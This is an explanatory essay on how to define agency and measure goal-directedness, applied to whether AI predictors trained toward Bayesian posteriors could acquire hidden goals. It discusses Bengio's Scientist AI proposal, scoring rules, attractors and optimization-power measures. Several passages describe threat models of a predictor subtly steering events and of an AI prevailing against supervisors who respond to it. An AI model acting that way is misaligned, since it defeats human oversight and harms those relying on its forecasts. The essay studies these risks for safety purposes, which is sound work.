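# Defining agency, and whether goal-directed predictors are common among possible predictors

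## Predictors, Bayesian posteriors and the question of agency

A predictor is a function that takes a question in some context and returns a probability. Weather models and insurers' tables of death rates are predictors, and nobody suspects them of having goals. The case is less clear for a large neural network that can assign a probability to almost any statement in plain language. People act on these probabilities, so small errors in certain predictions could push events toward a particular outcome. A small, recent literature in AI safety addresses whether a predictor could be an agent in this way, and how often one would be. It borrows most of its tools from older work on probability and optimization.

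### What a predictor is

*The Case for Scientist AI* is an explainer from LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that wants to build a very general predictor. In its example, the input is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output is a probability, 0.05. The language models behind today's chatbots also compute probabilities, but for the next piece of text. "The Earth is flat" may be a likely continuation of some web page, even though the probability that it is true is near zero.

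*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a Predictor, which assigns to each pair (x, y) of a context x and a statement y a number Q(y | x) strictly between 0 and 1, written with a fixed number of binary digits. It must also be stateless, meaning that the number depends only on the current pair and not on earlier queries. One could therefore write out any predictor as a table, though the table for an interesting predictor would be extremely long.

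In this example, half the coins in a box land heads 80% of the time, and the other half land heads 20% of the time. Someone draws a coin and starts flipping it. The question is always whether the next flip will land heads, and the context is the list of flips so far. Each of the last three columns is a complete predictor for these four contexts.

| Flips so far | Predictor A | Predictor B | Predictor C |
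|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| heads | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| heads, heads | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| tails | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

B ignores the evidence. C leans toward heads whatever happens. A follows Bayes' rule.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Before any flip, each of the two hypotheses about the coin has probability one half. These starting probabilities are the prior. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the data. After two heads, the likelihood is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for the 80% hypothesis and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for the 20% hypothesis. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood, which gives 0.32 and 0.02, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. The rescaled probabilities, 0.94 for the 80% hypothesis and 0.06 for the other, are the posterior. The forecast for the next flip is the average of the two hypotheses'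 forecasts, weighted by the posterior. This is 0.94 × 0.8 + 0.06 × 0.2, or 0.76, the value in the third row of column A. Statisticians call this average the posterior predictive.

The same recipe works with more than two hypotheses. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) proposes applying it to theories of the world in general, with a prior that falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to write a theory down. If each extra bit halves the weight, a theory ten bits longer than its rival starts with about a thousandth of the rival's weight and has to make up the difference by fitting the data better.

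A correctly computed posterior can still be wrong. Suppose someone slips a fair coin into the box. Predictor A has no hypothesis for a fair coin, so its forecasts never settle at 0.5 but drift between values near 0.2 and values near 0.8 as runs of heads and tails come and go. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues calls a predictor honest when its answers follow the posterior and are not influenced by the effects of giving them, so an honest predictor's answers can still be false.

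### Why log loss favours honest probabilities

To train a predictor one needs a score, and the usual one is log loss: minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what actually happened. A probability of 0.5 on the actual outcome costs one bit, and 0.25 costs two. Now let the true chance of heads be 0.68. A forecaster who reports 0.68 loses 0.904 bits on average. Reporting a timid 0.5 costs 1.000, and a bold 0.9 costs 1.166. In general, if the true chance is p and the report is q, the expected loss is

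−p log₂ q − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − q),

which has its only minimum at q = p. A score with this feature is a strictly proper scoring rule, in the terminology that Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, set out along with other examples.

The formula contains no term for preferring heads, but one can be added. If the loss counts double whenever the coin lands heads, the best report for the same coin rises from 0.68 to 0.81. Bengio and colleagues make a similar distinction in the 2025 paper. They argue that a classifier trained on plain log likelihood is not goal-directed, while one that artificially weights one class twice as heavily has a preference. That seems right as a description of the two training objectives, but whether the trained function is as neutral as its objective is a separate and harder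 question.

The calculation also treats p as fixed while q varies. Boeken and colleagues point out that John McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956: neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the event. But a published forecast of a bank run can start one, which makes p depend on q. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) notes that the usual argument for accurate reporting then no longer holds. The assumption is safe for an archive of past coin flips, because no forecast made today changes how those coins fell.

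### The posterior, the network and the system around it

A model that minimized log loss perfectly, with unlimited data and capacity, would compute exactly what predictor A computes. This is well known, and *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) gives a short proof. Suppose we draw many tasks from a prior, show a model some examples from each, and score its forecast of the next answer by log loss. By the argument just made about q and p, the best forecast for any set of examples is the true chance of the answer given those examples, which Bayes' rule shows is the posterior predictive.

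Real networks only approximate exact Bayesian prediction, though on small problems they come very close. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained one small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) on coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, and another on coins of every possible bias. On fresh coins of the first kind, the first network's total loss over 256 flips was 2.293 bits lower than the second's, compared with a gap of 2.290 bits between the two exact Bayesian calculations. In a harder test, they hid the structure of the data behind a code that changed with every sequence. After 1,024 symbols, the exact Bayesian forecast was 0.038 bits per symbol worse than a forecast made with full knowledge of the source. Two-layer networks were 0.13 to 0.14 bits worse than the same baseline, and only eight-layer networks with more training reached 0.040.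 The type of network also matters. In the tasks that Agarwal and colleagues built, transformers matched the uncertainty of the exact posterior to within about a thousandth of a bit, while the errors of plain feed-forward networks of similar size were orders of magnitude larger.

The networks also reproduced the posterior's errors. Feder and Urbanke scrambled the labels of a source so that it no longer belonged to the family the networks had trained on. In the more strongly structured of two settings, the exact Bayesian forecast remained 2.299 bits per symbol worse than a forecast made with full knowledge of the source, and the transformer remained 2.309 bits worse. All these comparisons depend on a posterior that someone can compute. Nobody can compute one for questions about the world at large, since that would mean enumerating every theory and averaging over all of them, so nobody can directly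 measure how far a general-purpose network is from its target.

The exact posterior is a mathematical object that the prior and the data fully determine, and the trained network is a function that approximates it. Users interact with the system of ordinary code around the network. In LawZero's design, this code, called the scaffold, decides what to release. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would yield five grams of a deadly toxin, and the network estimates the chance at 55%. Before anyone sees that figure, the scaffold has the network estimate how likely harm is if the figure is released, compared with releasing nothing. The estimated chance of harm if the figure is released is 30%, far above any sensible limit, so the user gets a symbol for "no prediction".

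A system built around a predictor can have agency even if the network has none. Someone could repeatedly ask the predictor what an agent would do to reach some goal, carry out each answer, and feed back the results. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this in the 2025 paper and treat it as misuse to guard against. The dispute over goal-directed predictors concerns goals in the network itself that nobody put there.

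### The space of possible predictors

The space of possible predictors is the set of all possible tables. With four rows and eight binary digits per entry, the coin example has 2³² possible tables, more than four billion. With a thousand questions, there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰, a number with over 2,400 digits. If the entries can be any real number, the space is infinite. Nearly all of these tables are noise, with entries that bear no relation to the data or to one another. A given network can represent only some of the tables, and training moves it from one to another to reduce the loss.

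The share of predictors that are goal-directed depends on how we weight the predictors, using what mathematicians call a measure. Take the four-row predictors that, like predictor C, give heads at least 0.9 in every row. If we draw each entry independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, they make up one ten-thousandth of the total. If we instead draw one number and copy it into all four rows, they make up a tenth. Training supplies one candidate measure. Engineers start training from random parameters, and this random draw makes some functions more likely than others. The resulting measure is called the initialization distribution, and the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues uses it to measure how common dangerous predictors are. It differs from the Bayesian prior, which spreads probability over the two hypotheses about the coin rather than over the four billion tables.

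### The Scientist AI proposal and its three questions

The question arose in its present form from a proposal called Scientist AI. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, first sketched the idea in a May 2023 blog post, *AI Scientists*. The 2025 paper turned it into a research plan, and on 3 June of that year he launched LawZero to carry it out, as TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* reported. The plan responds to the worry that networks trained to imitate people and then to please them pick up goals that no designer chose. It would train a predictor toward the Bayesian posterior on a fixed set of records, each marked either as an established fact or as something that somebody said, and would never adjust the predictor based on the effects of its answers once people use them. Such a predictor could help scientists or check the actions that a less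 trustworthy AI proposes. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the result disinterested, meaning that it has no stake in the outcomes of its predictions. Much of this is still only a proposal, and the 2026 article gives requirements for the step that marks the records but no algorithm.

Bengio's (2025) talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* compares the hoped-for predictor to the laws of physics, which have no preference among states of the world. (ELK is the problem of eliciting what a model has learned but does not report.) A very good simulator of those laws would forecast a flood or a dry summer without favoring either, and one could trust it for that reason. The comparison shows that predictive power can exist without preferences in principle, but it shows less about neural networks. Unlike the laws of physics, a network is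 obtained by adjusting billions of weights until a loss is low enough, and the worry is that this procedure might produce a predictor with preferences.

A predictor is a function that only returns numbers, so the first question is what agency in it would mean. In the talk, Bengio proposed recognizing agency by its results, as the achievement of goals despite randomness and even adversaries. Given a definition, one can ask how rare goal-directed predictors are among all predictors. Bengio's answer was that their share is exponentially small.

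The rarity of goal-directed predictors is not enough to determine how likely training toward a posterior is to produce one. Accurate predictors are also extremely rare, yet training finds them because the loss falls step by step along the way. The remaining question is whether anything in training also leads toward goal-directed predictors, perhaps by accident, before the network gets close to the posterior.

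## Agency as reaching a goal despite noise and opposition

In his 2025 talk, Bengio defines an agent as something that achieves its goals in spite of randomness and adversaries. This separates agents from things that merely cause events. A loose roof tile may break a window, but if the wind shifts, it will fall somewhere else. Bengio treats agency as a matter of degree, with the laws of physics at zero and an AI that could kill people who were trying to stay alive at the dangerous end.

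A system is an agent to the degree that it reaches the same target, meaning a set of outcomes that count as success, from many starting points, under many disturbances and against many opponents. Applying this definition requires specifying the target and the ranges of starting points, disturbances and opponents. The target also has to be small relative to the set of all possible outcomes, because almost any system would reach a very large one.

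This definition of agency as robust goal achievement does not refer to desires, beliefs or consciousness, so one can apply it to a predictor by varying the conditions and watching the results, without knowing how to recognize a desire among billions of weights. The idea is much older than today's neural networks, and philosophers had found most of its weaknesses by the late 1970s.

### From feedback to attractors

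The modern version began with work on a predictor. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, their short paper with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth grew out of this project.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, call behavior purposeful if one can interpret it as directed toward some final condition. They concede that this is vague and sharpen it with the engineering notion of negative feedback, in which the remaining distance to the goal controls what the object does next. A target-seeking torpedo has a purpose in this sense. A clock does not, because its orderly movement leads to no particular final state. A gun does not either, since one can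 fire it at random. Feedback can also make a machine miss its goal. For example, a machine that chases a moving light may overshoot, correct too hard, and swing more and more widely.

Another example in the paper is a cat that chases a mouse by running toward the place where the mouse will be. The paper calls this first-order prediction because the cat extrapolates only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order because the thrower must also predict the stone's path. Neither the cat nor the thrower allows for a target that changes course because it expects to be intercepted.

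Later philosophers tried to describe the behavior that feedback produces without mentioning the mechanism. *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology* (Kodaj, 2023) describes it using two properties. Plasticity, taken from R. B. Braithwaite (1947), means reaching the same end from a wide variety of starting points. Persistence, taken from Ernest Nagel (1977), means correcting course when something gets in the way. A hungry rat in a maze shows both, since it finds the food from any entrance and takes another passage if someone blocks one.

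Biologists still use the pair. McShea (2012), in *Upper-directed systems*, applies it to food-seeking animals, thermostats, torpedoes and even evolution. Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, describe dung beetles that roll their ball away from the pile before other beetles can steal it. A beetle holds its course over stones, through grass and across an experimenter's hand. But beetles steer by polarized light from the sky, and when researchers fitted them with shields that hid the sky, they could no longer find their way from the pile. A system can be very robust to one kind of disturbance but not to another, so a claim of robustness means little unless it specifies the disturbances.

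The version best known in AI safety comes from *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020). Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, even if it is perturbed along the way. One example is a team of builders sealed in a chamber with food, materials and a blueprint. If someone sneaks in at night and removes a wall, the builders put it back the next day. Flint counts the builders, the bricks and the chamber together as the optimizing system.

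Another of Flint's examples is a short program that computes the square root of two. It starts from a guess x and repeatedly moves it a little way down the slope of (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it still arrives at the same answer. With Flint's step size of 0.001, starting guesses between 0 and about 15.8 lead to √2. A guess of −1 leads to −√2, and from a guess of 100 the program overshoots and its estimates grow without limit. The basin is therefore smaller than Flint thinks, since he takes it to be every number the computer can store. This error doesn't affect his definition, and it illustrates his own point that every basin has a boundary.

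Flint grades optimizing systems by how many kinds of perturbation they can absorb and how large these can be. He also asks whether the part that optimizes is distinct from the part being optimized (duality), and whether a tiny change would give the system a different target (retargetability). A robot carrying a vase has both properties, because the robot is separate from the vase and changing a few of its memory cells will make it carry the vase somewhere else. A tree grows back after someone cuts it at the trunk, but no part of it is the optimizer, and changing the shape of its leaves would require editing the DNA in all of its cells at once.

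Bengio's definition lists adversaries separately from randomness, whereas persistence and Flint's perturbations don't distinguish a person who is trying to win from a gust of wind. This distinction makes a large difference to what a system must be able to do.

### Noise, the worst case and an opponent

Suppose a messenger has to cross a river by dawn. There are two bridges, East and West, and exactly one is closed at any moment. The messenger has time for two attempts, each at either bridge. Under the policy "always East", the messenger tries East again even after finding it closed. Under "East, then West", the messenger tries East first, then West if East is closed. Under "Coin", the messenger tosses a fair coin before each attempt to choose the bridge.

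Storms might bring a tree down across East on one night in ten and across West on the other nine. Or the tree might fall across whichever bridge makes the messenger's policy least likely to succeed, and stay there all night. Or a guard might block a bridge. The guard knows the policy and can switch bridges between attempts, but cannot see how the coin lands.

| Policy | Random storms | Worst place for a tree | Guard who knows the policy |
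|---|---|---|---|
| Always East | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| East, then West | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Coin | 75% | 75% | 75% |

"Always East" looks competent to anyone who only watches it in storms. "East, then West" gets the messenger across wherever the tree lies, but it fails every time against the guard, who waits at East and then walks to West. Tossing a coin before each attempt does worst in the storms and best against the guard. Each attempt fails with probability one half, so both fail a quarter of the time. No policy can guarantee more than 75% against this guard, because a guard who also tosses a coin before each attempt will stop half of all attempts whatever the messenger does.

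In symbols, let S(π, d) be the chance that policy π succeeds under disturbance d. Then

- success under noise is the average of S(π, d), weighted by how likely each d is;
- success in the worst case is the minimum of S(π, d) over all d on the list;
- success against an opponent is the minimum of S(π, a) over all rules a that choose the disturbance move by move, knowing π and what has happened so far.

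An opponent can always ignore what it knows and stick to one fixed disturbance, so the score against an opponent can never exceed the worst case over fixed disturbances, which can never exceed the average. A guarantee against opponents therefore also holds under noise, but a good record under noise doesn't guarantee a good one against opponents.

"In spite of adversaries" also has no definite meaning until someone sets limits on what the adversaries know and can do. If the guard could see the coin, or if there were two guards, every policy would score zero. People who supervise an AI are more like the guard than the storm, since they can study its behavior and change their response, but they cannot foresee everything it will do. An AI at the dangerous end of Bengio's scale would have to succeed against people with roughly those abilities.

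### Trying the definition on simple systems

A ball in a bowl rolls to the bottom from any point inside, and rolls back if someone pushes it. It therefore meets the requirement of many starting points and copes with many disturbances. But even a weak opponent can stop it by gluing a low ridge to the inside of the bowl. Flint compares a ball in a valley with the same system plus a robot whose job is to get the ball to the bottom. The robot can lift the ball over a ridge. He sees a continuous range of systems between these two, each robust to more kinds of interference than the last. On this definition, the ball has a very small amount of agency.

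A thermostat does better than a ball in a bowl. Set to 20 degrees, it heats a cold room to that temperature, and if someone opens a window it runs the heating for longer. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* gives a biological example, in which the kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it at rates that keep the blood about 90% water whether the animal drinks or sweats. Turning a dial also changes the thermostat's target, and the ball in a bowl has no equivalent. But a thermostat has no defense against someone who understands how it works, who could hold a bag of ice against the sensor and keep the heating on until the room is unbearable.

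A gas is a harder case, because judged by robustness alone it would be a better agent than the thermostat. A gas released in one corner of a sealed box spreads until it fills the box evenly. It does this from almost any starting arrangement and after almost any disturbance. Even if an opponent forces all the molecules back into the corner, they spread out again as soon as he lets go.

The requirement of a small target rules this out. Take 100 molecules, each equally likely to be in the left or the right half of the box. More than 96% of the possible arrangements have between 40 and 60 molecules on the left, so a gas that ends up in this range has not reached a small target. With a realistic number of molecules, the proportion is far closer to 100%. Flint makes the same argument about the universe as a whole, which drifts toward maximum disorder. Almost all configurations are already close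 to that state, so the universe is at most an extremely weak optimizing system.

This answer depends on counting arrangements of individual molecules. If we counted only how many molecules are on the left, there would be 101 possibilities, from 0 to 100, and the target range of 40 to 60 would cover 21 of them, about a fifth of the space instead of nearly all of it. Physics gives good reasons to count individual arrangements for a gas, but it is much less obvious how to count possible predictors.

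Daniel Filan used the bottle cap as a counterexample to definitions that require only that something confine the world to a small set of states. A cap keeps water molecules inside a bottle, where they can be arranged in far fewer ways than if they could be anywhere. Yet nobody would say that the cap is pursuing a goal. It is not an optimizer under Flint's definition, because the water starts in the target set of states and stays there, and the cap does nothing to bring back a molecule that is already outside.

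A chess program has to win against an opponent who is looking for a flaw in every move. Bengio's example in the talk is Go, where only a few of the available moves at each turn are any good against a reasonable opponent. Checkmate is also a small target, since most ways of moving the pieces do not lead to it. But a program that always answers the same position with the same move has the weakness of "East, then West", because an opponent who finds one winning line can repeat it in every game. Even without that weakness, an ordinary chess program has a great deal of agency relative to legal moves but none relative to physical interference, since it does nothing if someone knocks over the pieces or pulls out the plug.

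A physics simulator has no target. It forecasts that a ball in a bowl will end up at the bottom and that a ball on top of a dome will roll away. Its forecasts are good because they change with the starting point. Bengio gives the laws of physics a score of zero for this reason. This is consistent with giving the ball a score above zero, even though the ball only obeys those laws, because the tendency to return to one point belongs to the arrangement of bowl, ball and friction. Turning the bowl upside down removes that tendency without changing the laws.

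### Are attractors agents?

Many people will still find it absurd to say that a ball in a bowl has any agency. Bedau calls this the equilibrium problem. Pendulums, marbles and many other things settle into some state and return to it after a disturbance, so they are plastic and persistent, but they have no goals. Mathematicians call such a state an attractor, and Flint acknowledges that an optimizing system is a dynamical system with one or more attractors.

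Nagel tried to exclude these cases by requiring a goal-directed system to be governed by several variables that can change independently of one another. Bedau uses a series of pendulums to argue against this condition. A pendulum whose bob hangs from a rubber band that changes length with the temperature has two independent variables but no goal. Requiring two independent forces that restore the system to its goal would still admit a steel bob swinging above a magnet. Requiring those forces to be coordinated as well would exclude the kidneys and the muscles, which respond separately to the water in the blood and which Bedau regards as a genuine case of a goal-directed system.

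Nagel later suggested that the balance between disturbance and correction must come from the structure of the system, not from the laws of nature alone. His example was the governor of a steam engine, which stops regulating the speed once someone disconnects it. Bedau replies that a marble also stops returning to the bottom of a bowl once someone shatters the bowl. He adds that making the causes more complicated does not give a system a goal. A pendulum whose length depended on the number of vehicles crossing the Golden Gate Bridge would have no more of a goal than any other pendulum.

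Bedau concludes that goal-directedness also requires value. A marble in a bowl becomes part of a goal-directed system when its behavior does some good, for instance when it serves as an organ of balance in an imaginary animal. Kodaj objects that people can pursue worthless goals, such as counting the blades of grass in a garden for no reason. Bedau's condition also poorly suits the question about predictors. A definition of agency most needs to cover a predictor that steers events toward a catastrophe, and such a predictor might benefit nobody, including itself.

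Kodaj argues that the marble isn't persistent, because it gets stuck behind barriers placed in the bowl, whereas a rat climbs over them or goes around. This is a good reason to rank the rat above the marble, but a weaker reason to deny that the marble is persistent at all, since it does recover from pushes, and a high enough wall will stop a rat too.

*Defining optimization*, a page on the open problems of agent foundations (the theoretical study of what agents are), accepts the conclusion that attractors are optimizers and reserves the word "agent" for a more interesting subset. Babcock and McShea make a similar distinction. They consider a rock falling down a well goal-directed, though only minimally, but not an agent, because it controls no part of itself. A bacterium swimming toward food does control its flagellum. They also compare two swimmers moving away from a beach, one carried by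 a current and the other escaping from noisy children. Both are goal-directed, but only the second acts as an agent, because that swimmer is guided mainly from within. This criterion depends on the system's inner structure, which a definition by results leaves out.

The most useful criticism for AI comes from a review posted beneath Flint's essay. The reviewer argues that agency is optimization plus learning, meaning that an agent can steer any one of a whole class of worlds toward its goal without knowing beforehand which one it is in. The reviewer warns that without the learning requirement, worries about optimizing systems would have to include pandemics and runaway global warming, which are serious but need quite different remedies. The reviewer is right, and a graded definition can accommodate the point. If the range of starting points includes unfamiliar environments, the ball's score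 falls to almost nothing, while a system that can learn keeps most of its score. Conceding that the ball has a trace of agency therefore does little to weaken concern about a dangerous predictor, provided that the scale puts the two far apart.

### Does everything aim at where it ends up?

Every process ends somewhere, so one could say afterward that it was aiming there all along. *Defining optimization* compares this to the fact that, for any sequence of choices, one can invent a utility function that those choices maximize. To avoid this problem, one can name the target beforehand and then check whether the process still reaches it from a different starting point. After a break, billiard balls come to rest in one of a vast number of possible arrangements. If someone moves one ball a few inches while they are still rolling, they will come to rest in a different arrangement, so they were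 not tending toward the first. A satellite also fails this test, because after a nudge it settles into a new orbit and has no tendency to return to the old one.

A subtler objection, which Kodaj takes from Andrew Woodfield, is that one can inflate the number of starting points. Suppose a defective rat finds the food from only one place in the maze. If positions that differ by a single molecule count as distinct, the rat succeeds from an enormous number of them. Kodaj replies that one must describe the start and the end in equal detail. This answers the objection, but it also means that whether there are "many starting points" always depends on how one divides up the possibilities.

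Even with fair counting, behavior may fit several goals. Kodaj discusses a difficulty that Israel Scheffler raised. If a rat always defecates after eating, everything it does to reach the food also leads reliably to defecation. To find out which is the goal, an experimenter has to separate the two outcomes, for instance by preventing the rat from defecating and seeing whether it still goes for the food. The same would hold for a predictor whose answers tended to raise both a company's share price and its chief executive's pay. If the two always rose together, ordinary use would not reveal which one the answers favored.

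In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) thinks that such problems rule out a purely behavioral definition. A system's actual behavior is consistent with many different goals, and the problem is worse for goals the system never reaches. A salmon, for example, can be heading for its native stream even if the stream has dried up. Okasha thinks the best hope is to look for an inner representation of the goal. The salmon is a counterexample if the aim is to say what a goal is, but it matters less for safety, where the concern is systems that succeed. A more practical danger is that a system may fail under every condition tested and succeed under others, so its measured agency would be far too low.

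### Where the system stops

Rosenblueth and colleagues examined the inputs and outputs of an object "relatively abstracted from its surroundings", but they did not say how to choose the object. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, pointed out that under their definition a still object exhibits behavior if the things around it are moving. Nagel, in a 1961 book that Suppes (2012) quotes in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, had a broader doubt. He thought it at least an open question whether the distinction between goal-directed systems and others always has an objective basis or sometimes depends on the perspective from which one views the system. Before Newton, for example, people thought falling stones and rising smoke were seeking their natural places, but later physics stopped treating them as goal-directed.

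Flint treats the engine and its object as one closed system and asks only whether the whole tends toward a target. He thinks there may be no answer to which part is doing the optimizing. Filan had asked whether a man's liver is an optimizer for his bank balance, since he could not earn money without it. Flint replies that this is like asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting.

That claim is reasonable for livers, but it doesn't answer the question about predictors. Flint classes a network that recognizes faces as an AI system but not an optimizing system. A stateless predictor considered alone isn't an optimizing system either, because nothing in it moves toward anything. A basin of attraction can exist only in the larger system made up of the predictor, the people who read its answers and the world they act on.

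This larger system may be robust for reasons unrelated to the predictor. For example, a town that rebuilds after every flood will be standing in twenty years whatever the forecasts were. To attribute an outcome to the predictor, one has to replace it with a different predictor, keep the people and the river the same, and check whether the outcome still occurs as reliably.

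## Measuring agency in bits

If we replace a predictor to see whether an outcome still occurs, the answer depends on which replacement we pick. If we instead draw many replacements at random, we can measure how unusual the original is by the share that do as well as it does. The smaller the share, the more unusual the original. We can express this in bits, with each additional bit halving the share, so one in two is one bit, one in four is two bits, and one in 1,024 is ten bits.

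### Scoring an outcome

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, gave the version from which most later work starts. It requires a ranking of the possible outcomes, from worst to best by the lights of the suspected goal, and a way of measuring the space of outcomes. If there are finitely many, one can simply count them. The optimization power of an outcome x is then

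OP(x) = −log₂ (share of outcomes at least as good as x).

Suppose there are eight outcomes. Two of the eight, or one quarter, are at least as good as the second best, so reaching the second best takes 2 bits. Reaching the best takes 3 bits, and reaching the worst takes none.

The logarithm keeps very large numbers manageable. For example, someone who shuffled the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion tries to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's. The logarithm also lets us add the scores of unrelated targets. If one target takes 2 bits and an unrelated one takes 3, random choice hits both with probability 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/32, which is 5 bits.

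Yudkowsky interprets the share as the probability of doing this well if nothing were optimizing, so a high score is evidence that something was. But the score isn't the probability that an optimizer exists. As a commenter on the essay points out, if we know that any optimizer in some setting would reach at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance would do that well only once in 1,024 tries.

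The measurement also depends on which ranking is used. Thirty coin flips always produce some sequence, and the result is worth 30 bits to anyone who wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky argues that stating what a mind wants and how powerful it is should take fewer words than it saves in describing what happens next. For a coin that always lands heads, "it wants to land heads" is no shorter than "it always lands heads".

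### From outcomes to policies

A single outcome cannot separate skill from luck. The winner of a lottery with a million tickets has reached a 20-bit outcome without any skill at all. A definition based on reliable success needs a score for the policy, meaning the rule that picks the actions. Yudkowsky mentions this extension, in which one asks how improbably good a plan's expected results are among all possible plans. If S(π) is the success of policy π, then

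bits(π) = −log₂ Pr[S(π′) ≥ S(π)],

where π′ is a policy drawn at random. S can stand for average success under noise, success in the worst case or success against an opponent, and the score will differ accordingly.

The messenger with two attempts at two bridges, one of them closed, has four policies that don't involve chance: East twice, West twice, East then West, and West then East. Each gets equal weight. With a tree in the worst place, East then West and West then East always succeed. They make up half of the policies, so each scores one bit. East twice fails completely, so every policy does at least as well and it scores zero. Against the guard who knows the policy, all four fail and score zero. Tossing a coin before each attempt succeeds 75% of the time against this guard. None of the four can match that, so its score is infinite unless the comparison includes other policies that toss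 coins.

For his Go example, Bengio supposes that about one move in a hundred is good, and that a player has to find a good one about a hundred times. A player who moves at random succeeds with probability

0.01¹⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰.

The negative base-2 logarithm of this number is about 664, so a winning game takes about 664 bits, or 6.64 per move. Bengio proposes this quantity as a measure of agency and uses it to argue that goal-directed predictors are rare.

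The calculation is only an illustration. It assumes that the random player chooses each move independently, with every legal move equally likely, that the share of good moves stays the same throughout the game, and that a single bad move loses. If the player could make ten bad moves out of the hundred and still win, the figure would fall to about 554 bits. If the random player knew enough to consider only five sensible moves each time, one of them good, the figure would fall to 232 bits. The strength of the opponent matters even more. When both players move at random, each wins about half of the games, so a win corresponds to about one bit.

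The assumption about sensible moves also affects how people judge machines. Yudkowsky observes that solutions obvious to a person seem to take no effort, so people tend to compare a machine with those solutions instead of with random search. So a program can look stupid even when it does hundreds of bits better than chance.

### Winning once and winning against every reply

The 664 bits cover a single game. Someone who memorized the winning moves of that game would have all 664 bits but would probably lose the next game if the opponent replied differently. To win reliably, a player needs a good move for every position the opponent can bring about.

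A small game shows how fast the requirement grows. The player moves three times, and in every position one move in a hundred is good. After each of the player's first two moves, the opponent has two possible replies. The player moves from three positions in a single game, so winning it takes 3 × 6.64, or about 20 bits. A policy that wins whatever the opponent does needs a good move for seven positions (one at the first move, two at the second and four at the third), which takes about 47 bits.

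With a hundred moves and still only two replies to each, there are 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 positions to prepare for, and the requirement rises from 664 bits to about 8 × 10³⁰ bits. The smaller figure applies to an obstacle like a storm, which doesn't respond to what the agent does, and the larger to one like a guard, who does. An AI that had to prevail over people who could respond to it would need the larger kind of score.

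Go programs beat the best human players without storing 8 × 10³⁰ bits, which no computer could do, because a comparatively short program works out moves for all the positions. The count above treats the right move in each position as a separate achievement. Yudkowsky describes a related ambiguity with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer. Its programmers wrote it once, while the program had to search for good moves in every game. Counting the program once and counting every move are both legitimate, but they give very different numbers for the same player.

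### Charging for the goal

In the examples so far, the goal was fixed in advance, such as crossing the river or winning at Go. We don't know a predictor's goal beforehand, and if we can choose the goal after seeing the behavior, every policy gets an excellent score. Suppose a predictor answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and each answer was set by a coin toss. If the goal is "give exactly these answers", only one of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of answers achieves it, so the predictor scores 1,000 bits. Any other set of answers can get the same score if we choose the goal to match it, so the score doesn't distinguish a scheming predictor from one that answers at random.

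The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy discusses this difficulty in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). Armstrong and Mindermann argued on such grounds that behavior alone can hardly ever justify ascribing a utility function to anything. Kosoy disagrees and proposes to remedy the difficulty by subtracting the length of the goal's description from the score.

The coin-toss table scores 1,000 bits, but subtracting the bits needed to state its goal leaves roughly nothing. The goal is "give exactly these answers", and stating it means listing the answers, which takes about 1,000 bits for nearly every table. There are fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ descriptions under 990 bits long, so fewer than one table in a thousand can have one that short.

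One version of Kosoy's measure is

g′(π) = max over U and M of { −log₂ Pr[π′ does at least as well as π on U] − K(U, M) }.

U is a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible history of what the policy observes and does. M is a universal computer, which can run any program, and the choice of M determines the beliefs attributed to the policy before it observes anything. K(U, M) is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies both. The maximum selects the most favorable interpretation of the behavior, after a penalty for the interpretation's length. Kosoy slightly prefers a variant that replaces the first term with the length of the shortest policy that does at least as well on U.

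If random policies were tables filled in by coin tosses, trivial policies would score high even after subtracting the bits needed to describe the goal. Consider a predictor that answers yes to all 1,000 questions. The goal "always say yes" takes perhaps ten bits to describe, and only one random table in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ achieves it, so the predictor would score about 990 bits. By the same reasoning, a rock would score as a strong agent with the goal of lying still. Kosoy avoids this by drawing random programs instead of random tables, with shorter programs more likely. Programs that always answer yes are then common, so the predictor's score falls to about zero.

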